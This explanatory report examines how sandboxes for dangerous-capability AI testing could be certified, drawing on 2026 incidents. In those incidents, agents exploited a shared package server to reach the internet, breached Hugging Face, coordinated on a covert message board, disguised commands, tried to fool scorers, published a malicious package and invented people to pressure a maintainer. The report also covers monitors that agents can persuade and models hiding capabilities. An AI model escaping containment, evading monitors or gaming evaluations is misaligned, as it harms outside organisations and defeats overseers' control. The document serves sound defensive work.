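# Certifying Containment and Sandboxes for Evaluating Dangerous AI Systems

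## What a sandbox is for and what certifying one would mean

An AI sandbox is a restricted computing environment for testing an AI system. Like the sandboxes programmers have long used for software they do not trust, it is meant to keep whatever the program does inside from harming machines and people outside. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers now depend on sandboxes for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do seriously harmful things, such as break into computer networks. Sandboxes sometimes fail to contain the systems being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, reported that in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing for their maximum hacking ability got into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work.

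Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a defined object meets defined requirements. To certify a sandbox, someone other than its owner would have to check it against those requirements. This is much less obviously possible for an enclosure that has to hold a system able to plan and retry than for a kettle or a crash helmet.

### Why evaluators switch safeguards off

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They can observe hacking ability only when a system acts, so tests of it are more like practical exercises. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes one such test from late 2024. Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing for a team at the AI developer Anthropic,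 launched a thousand copies of an AI program, each with instructions to hack into a computer or website and steal data. The copies attacked simulated targets, and a report of success came within minutes. Systems that can run code, use other software and pursue a goal over many steps are called agents.

A publicly released model would normally refuse such an order, because developers train models to refuse help with attacks and put filters around them. These refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so one that could take over a hospital's network but declines to try gets the same score as one that could not. The ability still matters, since somebody may later talk the model out of refusing, or steal it and remove the safeguards. Evaluators therefore often reduce or disable the safeguards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November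 2026, gives advice for such tests and cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

With the refusals gone, the sandbox has to provide the protection. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions a growing number of evaluations that test whether an agent can escape a sandbox.

### How evaluation differs from deployment

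Lu (2026) argues in *Safe AI Evaluation* that testing differs too much from deployment, or ordinary use, for the controls that protect a deployed model to carry over. Designers build deployment controls around abilities that somebody has already assessed. During an evaluation those abilities are still unknown, so a control may meet behaviour that nobody planned for. Testers may also deliberately relax some controls that would stay on in deployment, to see what those controls would otherwise suppress.

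When ordinary software fails a test, it stops, and a programmer edits it and runs the test again. An agent that fails can replan within the same run, try another tool, search elsewhere, hand part of the work to another agent or write new code. Testers often fix the outcome and leave the method open, which puts strong pressure on the agent to find any method that works. Lu points out that if the intended route cannot solve the task, the real internet may become useful as a means to the goal. The agent need not want freedom for this to happen. Lu's point also suggests that a badly designed task with no legitimate solution puts extra strain on the sandbox.

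Lu's remedy is to nest the controls. Testers may relax safeguards within the sandbox, while an outer boundary, the last set of barriers between the evaluation and the outside world, stays in force throughout. Testers can then let an expected failure continue, such as an agent breaking out of an inner compartment, to learn what the agent does next. Doing this in deployment would be reckless. They must stop when containment is under threat or the run reaches agreed limits. Testers can also record more and flag weaker signs of trouble than the operator of a public service, who has to keep false alarms down.

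The outer boundary may be able to hold against a very capable system, because a network rule can block the public internet however the agent plans to complete its task. The barrier therefore need not be as capable as the system it contains. Lu calls this solve-verify asymmetry and admits that it does not extend to every safety property. The argument is good, but it applies only to rules that engineers have configured correctly. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote that guidance with two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA.

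A containment failure is any effect of an evaluation on systems or people outside the agreed boundary. An unsanctioned action is anything the system under test does that its task and permissions did not cover, whether or not it crosses a technical barrier. This is close to what NIST calls an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's word for the most advanced AI), which covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls, whether or not they affect an outside party. Containment failures and unsanctioned actions can occur separately. If an agent reads a forbidden file inside the sandbox, it has taken an unsanctioned action, but containment has held. If a tester mistakenly enters a real company's address and the agent attacks it as told, containment has failed even though the agent followed its instructions.

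### The parts of a sandbox

The word "sandbox" covers quite different things. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define one as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. They break it into eight parts:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

U is the system under test, and E is a model of the world around it, such as a mock company network. B is the boundary, C is the set of inputs and disturbances the experimenter can vary, M is the monitoring, and I is the means of intervention. A is the evidence that survives the run, and R is the residual risk, meaning whatever may still get out despite the controls. The definition excludes benchmarks, which fix a task and a scoring method but need not contain anything. It is also wider than that of a regulatory sandbox,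 a legal arrangement for supervised trials that may involve no technical barrier.

The boundary for a hacking test usually begins with a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of programs that the operating system keeps apart from everything else on the computer. Containers on the same machine normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. To escape, a program needs a flaw in the software or hardware that maintains the imitation, which generally offers fewer ways to attack it. UK AISI's toolkit supports both and offers virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

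A sandbox may enclose a model's actions without enclosing the model. In Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework, the model and Inspect both run outside the sandbox. When the model requests code execution, Inspect sends the command into the sandbox. This helps keep the testing software out of the agent's reach, but UK AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day attack Inspect's own code through the data it sends back.

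Network rules determine what the sandbox can reach. The strictest option is an air gap, which means the sandbox has no network connection to outside systems. For tests that need outside resources, NIST recommends a strict allowlist (the only outside addresses or services the sandbox may reach), with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Every entry on the allowlist is an opening, so the sandbox's security depends partly on the security of the server at the other end.

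Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program use other systems. An agent that finds a powerful key can get into those systems without exploiting a software flaw. NIST advises developers to give agents only the access their task requires, a principle known as least privilege, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

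Monitoring records commands, tool use and network traffic, ideally from a place the agent cannot access. Lu would also hide the findings from the agent, since a capable one may behave differently if it detects the monitoring. Stop controls end the run. An agent may have started other programs or scheduled later work, so Lu pairs shutdown with an independent check that everything has stopped. The Australian Signals Directorate lists tests of the emergency shutdown among its key actions.

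The parts of a sandbox can differ greatly in strength. UK AISI's protocol grades isolation separately for the tools the model may use, the host computer and the network. A virtual machine with an open internet connection has strong host isolation but almost no network isolation, and a reader told only that a test was "sandboxed" can't know this.

### Early work on containment

The underlying problem is older than modern AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data while making sure it cannot pass the data to anyone else. He noticed that programs can leak data through channels that nobody designed for communication. For instance, a program might vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can read the pattern.

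Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, took up the question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. They saw an awkward circle in testing such a system, because the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. Their container had to do six things:

- prevent unintended input and output channels
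- protect logs and debugging information from the AI
- support reliable checks that halt the system when it misbehaves
- make runs reproducible
- allow the hardware to return to a clean state after each test
- keep simultaneous experiments from communicating

An air gap meets only part of this list. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, note that disconnecting the network does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware, which an AI could modify so that something persists into a later run. They also searched a public database of software flaws and found that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked. They proposed combining several dissimilar mechanisms so that a flaw in one would not open the whole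 container.

Both papers discuss superintelligent systems that might manipulate their keepers, and some of that discussion remains speculative. Their engineering proposals are more relevant today. NIST's 2026 practices include single-use infrastructure, which serves much the same purpose as a clean reset, and limits on communication between agents. Reproducibility is harder to achieve. The 2016 paper called for all randomness to come from a known starting value, but NIST describes today's agents as nondeterministic. A tester who sees an escape attempt once may not be able to reproduce it, which is a problem for certification based on repeatable tests.

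The 2017 guidelines present containment as a tool for testing and developing safer systems, and explicitly not as a long-term solution to AI safety. They also contain an early argument for outside checks, which is that anyone can design a security system they cannot break themselves, so confidence has to come from time and careful review by many independent experts.

### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

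"Independent review" can mean several things, and discussions of AI safety tend to confuse them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard for checking everything from products to management systems, defines the usual terms. The table follows its definitions where they are plain and adds the safety case, a term from safety engineering. The sandbox examples are illustrations.

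| Activity | Meaning | Everyday example | What it might be for a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure | A laboratory drops a crash helmet on an anvil and measures the shock inside | Staging a known escape attempt and recording whether any traffic gets out |
| Inspection | Examining an object and deciding whether it conforms to requirements | A mechanic looks over a car at its yearly roadworthiness check | Reading the network rules line by line |
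| Audit | Gathering information about an object and judging it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand | An auditor compares a restaurant's fridge records with its food-safety rules | Checking whether staff revoked credentials after every run |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use | An oil-platform operator sets out why the crew could survive a fire | Arguing why a given agent could not reach the internet from a given sandbox |
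| Certification | An independent body's formal statement that an object meets requirements | A certifier approves a model of child car seat | Stating that a given sandbox configuration meets a containment standard |
| Accreditation | An authoritative body's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent | A national body assesses the laboratory that crash-tests the seats | Recognising a laboratory as fit to test sandboxes |

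A certifier may draw on all the other kinds of work, but a certificate adds an independent judgment of whether the evidence is good enough. A test produces only a result, and the owner of a system, who normally writes its safety case, has an incentive to find that case persuasive. Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule for any such argument, under which a claim can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. For example, even excellent monitoring records do not support a claim about the network boundary if nobody has tested the boundary.

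Independence also has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech. ISO/IEC define first-party work as assessment by whoever provides the object being assessed, or is that object. Second-party work is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser, and third-party work by a body that is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control still does first-party work. By that standard, an AI developer that hires contractors to check its sandbox is carrying out a first-party assessment. An outside evaluator that wants to run its tests in the developer's sandbox looks more like a second party, because it has a user's interest in the sandbox.

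### Whether anyone certifies sandboxes now

As of 4 December 2026, no body is publicly known to certify sandboxes for dangerous-capability evaluation, though a private scheme could exist. Official activity in the autumn of 2026 consisted of voluntary guidance and legislative plans. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called the NIST document of 16 October the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The document's ten practices are voluntary and do not include certification. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they do include using independent external auditors. Six large American technology companies promised in September to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR found that such evaluators have no uniform rules and are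 exposed to conflicts of interest.

Australia may go further. On 10 November its government announced plans for mandatory protections, including independent evaluation of models, and a regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). There was no draft legislation at that point. A law could require models to be evaluated without requiring certification of the sandboxes used to evaluate them.

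A certifier would also need a standard to certify against. The chief executive of the software vendor Coder, writing in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, surveyed the better-known security frameworks and found almost nothing that scores the containment of a single sandbox. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but his description of the gap fits the official guidance, which lists good practices and sets no grades. The closest he found was a taxonomy from March 2026, still under community review, which divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means the program inside can ignore the restriction, and a score of 3 means the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in place. The taxonomy offers a way to compare designs and could become part of a standard, but it doesn't set the score needed to hold a given agent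 or specify how long a score stays accurate after somebody changes the configuration. Lu, writing in November, still lists as a research problem the question of which findings about evaluation controls one team can adopt from another, and under what conditions.

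## How containment failed in the evaluations of 2026

There is no standard to certify against, so a certifier's best guide is the record of sandboxes that have failed. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed evaluations in which AI agents had acted against real organisations. Some agents broke through a barrier, others found a connection that should have been closed, and those in the British tests used internet access their testers had deliberately given them. In every case the operator held a false belief about the sandbox. A certifier needs to know what that belief was, who discovered it was wrong, how long they took, and whether an ordinary check would have revealed the error sooner.

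### OpenAI and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can turn a software weakness into a working attack. In July OpenAI ran it on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent research model that it never meant to release, with the usual safety filters off. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, each agent worked in its own container with no direct connection to the internet. An internal server fetched the software packages the agents needed, which OpenAI believed would keep the agents offline. But agents exploited previously unreported flaws in the server to reach the internet through it.

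Once outside, the agents collected login credentials exposed on public sites. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's live systems, where they took more credentials and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that on 16 July Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already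 replaced two of them. This was twelve days after the agents reached the internet and nine days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face.

OpenAI had been receiving warnings for much longer than that:

- **26 May.** During a training run, agents used the package server to reach the internet. Around the same time an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on the server and getting online where the rules forbade it.
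- **27 June.** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to pass messages and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- **5 July.** The server had failed the night before under the agents' activity. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about.
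- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Early the next day agents were on the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The second failing is more interesting for certification. On 27 June the alarm worked and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but they seem to have lacked a rule that such a finding ends the run. Lu allows an inner failure to continue on the condition that testers stop when containment is under threat, and that condition would have applied here. Staging a similar alert and watching how the on-call staff responded would probably have exposed the gap, which a line-by-line reading of the network rules would not have done.

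The hidden flaw is harder to deal with because no inspection can list undiscovered weaknesses. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. A tester who stopped there would have passed it, but a day and a half later agents got out through a different flaw. A certifier could still have asked what would happen if an agent took over the server, because many sandboxes shared it and it had its own path to the internet. OpenAI did have a second barrier, but the two barriers were not independent. When an agent broke out of its sandbox on 9 July and tried to connect to the internet directly, the network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through the package server, which those controls allowed.

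Stopping the agents was also slow. The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin halting ExploitGym until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a host machine. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but they later found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Earlier agents had also left key material in the server's storage, which agents running on a different model found on 19 July and used to regain administrator control. Babcock and colleagues had worried about this kind of persistence from one run to the next.

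OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, so the isolation between sandboxes had failed as well as the containment around them. METR also found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. A test showing that a sandbox holds one agent therefore doesn't show that it will hold a thousand copies running at once.

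Much of the pressure to break containment came from the tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR likewise found that agents who looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. The evaluators hadn't intended to set impossible tasks, and it isn't always easy to tell whether a software weakness can be exploited. But a task that every model has failed on every attempt is easy to flag. The two accounts differ a little on motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built such a check.

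The agents also tampered with the record. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent disguised at least one command as another, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These claims may concern different records, and a certifier who can't tell whether they do should rely only on logs that the agent cannot alter.

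METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response. The chronology of missed warnings therefore depends on OpenAI's own account, though a company has little reason to invent one that makes it look bad.

### The tests run with Irregular

Irregular is a security-testing company that builds evaluation environments for several AI developers. In the cases that came to light in July and August, those environments were connected to the internet, although the developers believed they were not and the models had been told the same in their instructions. The agents could therefore reach the internet without having to defeat any safeguard.

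Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs had ended in unauthorised access to real systems, and Anthropic grouped them into three incidents. All began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

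In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. It got into the real company's systems and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then concluded the company was real and stopped.

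Hardly anyone noticed the incidents at the time. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, but the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had detected nothing. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The earliest run dated from April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for up to three months.

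Even that search was incomplete. The AI agent Anthropic used to pick out the relevant transcripts missed a set from sandboxes that nobody knew had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic reported in a later alignment assessment that the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

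Other Irregular customers had the same problem. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had exploited a real website after mistaking it for the fictional target, and OpenAI (2026) published an account six days later. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular test. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes an Irregular spokesperson calling this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", and notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes a statement in which Irregular stressed that no model had carried out a "sandbox escape".

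Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published later in August, traces the disclosures to one evaluation scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized firm. Irregular's engineers picked a name for the firm and checked that no real company used it, but they missed a little-known website. Most models attacked the simulated firm as intended, but a few attacked the real site, which was poorly secured. Irregular says such cases came up in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. It adds that they are hard for monitoring tools to detect because nearly everything in a hacking test looks like an attack.

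Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized that account in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objecting that a shared root cause is not a single incident. Irregular gave no total count of incidents, according to the article. Woodward also noted that Irregular had given three different explanations for the name clash: human oversight, an obscure website, and the chance that new websites appear after a test is designed. Rechecking names before every run would help only with the last.

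Anthropic's account supports Woodward's objection. It describes a different fictional scenario for each of the first three incidents, and a clash of names cannot explain the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The open connection explains all of these incidents. If the connection had been closed, a model could have attacked the wrong name without reaching anyone's systems.

A simple check before the first run, trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, would have caught this. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It attributes the fault to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers, so perhaps neither side knew who was responsible for the check. Although an outside evaluator was running these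 tests, neither company's account mentions an independent check of the sandbox.

### The UK institute's open connection

UK AISI knew that its agents had internet access but was wrong about what they would do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs that used seven models to compare two simulated networks. Virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems. Staff had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. They had also switched off the developers' filters.

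In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The institute has found no real-world harm from these actions, though it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

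The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the 28th the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff terminated every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, by far the quickest stop in any of these cases. But the alert came after the fact from general network monitoring, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran.

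The agents' out-of-scope behaviour was a containment failure in the sense used here, although ComplexDiscovery insists that such behaviour is a different problem from a sandbox escape. The institute found that no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. But OpenAI explains that the institute had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, and the agents' actions affected people well beyond them. No technical barrier enforced the boundary the testers had in mind. The prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet.

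An inspector could have caught this on paper by noticing that the agents needed only a supply of tools but had access to the whole internet. An allowlist would have removed most of the unneeded access. The institute says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The runs in question began four days after OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face.

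### Engineering lapse or model misbehaviour

People who have studied these incidents disagree about what went wrong. Some see ordinary engineering failures, such as an open connection, a shared server, or an alert that nobody acted on. Others see bad behavior that developers had failed to train out of their models. The companies' own statements contain both views, and Anthropic has moved from one towards the other.

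In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). The harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic's models had been told to capture a flag and wrongly assured that they were offline, so they treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. Irregular similarly argues that most leading models could have broken into the badly secured website, and that the episode therefore reveals little about any particular model.

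Treating the failures as engineering mistakes explains why models from three competing companies all escaped from environments built by one supplier, and why many of the attacks were ordinary. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and similar basic lapses, and the company still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

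It explains less well why models behaved differently once they were outside. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real and carried on, whereas the research model stopped. At UK AISI, some agents went out of bounds because a faulty prompt had led them to think the task had no legitimate solution, but others did so with all the instructions they needed. The difference between Mythos 5's 17 out-of-bounds actions in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's two in 35 proves less than it seems to, because most of Mythos 5's came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

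Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments on the transcripts. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the run, without the history, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

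A later experiment compared models in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the models responded so differently to the same opening, the opening can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic is cautious about the figures because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. The research model's good behaviour may also have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

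OpenAI found a more likely cause of its own incident in the training that produced its research model. Agents earned rewards for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and they did both more as training went on. OpenAI's summary of the investigation calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot. METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, which is hard to attribute to a configuration error.

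The two readings conflict less than the argument suggests. Engineering faults explain how agents reached outsiders, while the models' dispositions help explain why so many tried and why some continued after the signs were clear. Certifiers have to put engineering first, because a sandbox exists to hold a system whose behaviour nobody can yet vouch for. A developer therefore can't excuse a breach by blaming the model's behaviour. UK AISI likewise concludes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect the boundary.

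Misbehaviour still matters to the certifier because it determines how hard and in what way agents will push against containment, and because it can disable a safeguard. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor as well. OpenAI says its own version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Both companies may be right about their own cases, but a monitor that the agent can persuade should not count as a barrier independent of the agent.

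### Classes of fault

The faults fall into five classes, and most incidents involved more than one. The checks in the last column are suggestions drawn from the cases.

| Fault class | Meaning | Where it occurred in 2026 | A check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw | A barrier, or a service it depends on, has a weakness that nobody has found | OpenAI's package server | Assume that an agent controls the service, and test whether anything else stops outbound traffic |
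| False belief about isolation | The operator thinks a connection is closed when it is open | Irregular's environments, in tests of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models | Try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before every run |
| Misuse of permitted access | An agent uses access that it legitimately has for a purpose nobody approved | UK AISI's internet connection; the message board on OpenAI's package server | Compare the access with what the task needs, and remove the rest |
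| Late detection | Effects reach outsiders well before the operator realises | About seven months for Anthropic's January incident, twelve days at OpenAI after agents got back online, up to three days at UK AISI | Stage a harmless breach and time how long staff take to notice it and act |
| Incomplete stop | Part of a run, or something it left behind, stays active after the operator steps in | OpenAI's overlooked model version and the keys left on its server | After a shutdown, have someone else search for running copies, working credentials and leftover files |

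## Stating what is to be certified: contents, boundary and barriers

The operators in the 2026 cases could all have described their tests as sandboxed. Outsiders would have learned very little from that description, because almost no observation could have proved it wrong. A certifier needs a claim specific enough that a test could show it to be false and a customer can tell whether it covers the run they have in mind.

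### The form of the claim

To certify a sandbox as "secure" would leave open what it is secure against and whom it protects. A more useful claim has this form:

> This configuration, holding systems up to this hazard class, under these conditions, keeps these effects inside this boundary.

The configuration is the design type, meaning the exact arrangement of machines, software versions, network rules and credentials that was tested. It must include everything the sandbox depends on. A description of a single OpenAI container, for example, would have left out the shared package server. Lu wants evaluators to recheck a control whenever its configuration changes, which they can do only if the description is precise enough to reveal a change. Singh and colleagues list suitable records for isolation controls, including the runtime policy, a network diagram and a digest of the software image (a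 short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the image).

The hazard class is a grade given to the system under test according to the harm it could do if it got out. Rules for hazardous-materials packages likewise limit what each package may contain, but a radioactive source doesn't look for a way out of its package. In a hacking test, the skill that would do the harm outside is also the skill that defeats the barriers. The class therefore has to tell a certifier how much is at stake and how hard the agents can push. A simple illustrative scale might be:

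- **Class 1** could break into systems with weak passwords or known flaws that nobody has repaired.
- **Class 2** could work its way through an ordinary, well-maintained company network over many steps.
- **Class 3** could find and exploit flaws that nobody has reported, including flaws in the sandbox's own software.

On this scale, the agents in OpenAI's July test belong in Class 3. Anthropic's models got into real companies mostly through weak passwords, but that doesn't put them in Class 1, because it shows only how little skill was needed to break into those targets. The claim should also limit the number of copies of an agent, because OpenAI's agents gained so much by working together.

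The conditions cover what the agents are asked to do, for how long, with which tools and under whose supervision. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) proposes a protocol that would supply most of them. Under it, evaluators state the objective and scope, list every tool, credential and outbound path, test those paths before the run, and keep the network records and transcripts. They also decide beforehand who can pause a run, who escalates a problem and who notifies outsiders. Lu would also require a run to stop when staff can no longer monitor it adequately.

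The list of effects to contain should include network traffic, messages to people, any use of outside credentials, and anything that outlasts the run. A claim limited to traffic would miss much of what happened in 2026, when an agent in the UK AISI tests invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer and agents at OpenAI left keys behind for later agents.

Certifiers have to choose the boundary before they see the results, because the choice can determine whether an incident counts as a containment failure. For example, OpenAI's agents read secrets on the company's own systems. This was a containment failure if the boundary was around the evaluation network, but a serious internal incident if it was around the whole company. Either choice is defensible. A boundary around a virtual machine isn't enough, since in the UK tests the agents didn't break out of their virtual machines,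 but strangers still received their messages. A better boundary encloses the systems and people that have agreed to take part.

"Keeps" is the hardest word in the claim to define. It needs a measured pass mark and can't mean "will always keep", because, as Lu points out, a successful check confirms only the conditions that somebody checked.

### Choosing a hazard class before the evaluation

To choose a strong enough sandbox, evaluators need to know how much harm a model could do, which is what the evaluation is supposed to measure. Lu's nested controls reduce the danger of guessing wrong, but evaluators still have to decide which class to assume.

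Grading the sandbox and the model separately removes some of the difficulty. A certifier can rate a sandbox for Class 2 without seeing any particular model, by testing it against attacks that a Class 2 system could mount. Whoever admits a new model to the sandbox still faces the circularity, but can assume the worst, start with strict isolation and relax it in stages, or infer the model's class from earlier models.

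Assuming the worst means putting every untested model in the top class. This requires no forecast, and for some barriers it is less demanding than it sounds. A computer with no network connection, for example, gives a highly capable agent no more network access than a weak one. Barriers made of complicated software are harder, because one can always imagine an agent that knows another flaw in the virtual machine. A certifier can limit this assumption by granting the agent full control of everything inside a named barrier and testing what remains. The drawback of assuming the worst is that routine tests of modest models also need the strongest enclosure, and tests that depend on live services can't run at all.

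In staged relaxation, evaluators start with the model isolated, measure what it can do, and open the sandbox gradually. Singh and colleagues describe a similar progression for robots, from simulation to real hardware to supervised field trials. Before each new stage, they ask engineers to state the new assumption being tested and the controls added to limit its consequences.

The early measurements may be too low, though. Lu warns that a capable agent may recognise an evaluation and conceal what it can do. An agent that tries its best may also do badly because it lacks information. Siddik cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of critical, publicly known flaws with their descriptions and 7% without them. If an evaluator saw only the 7%, judged the model harmless and opened the network, the agent could look up the missing descriptions just as containment weakened.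 Evaluators should therefore supply inside the sandbox whatever the next stage would make available, and measure again before they open anything.

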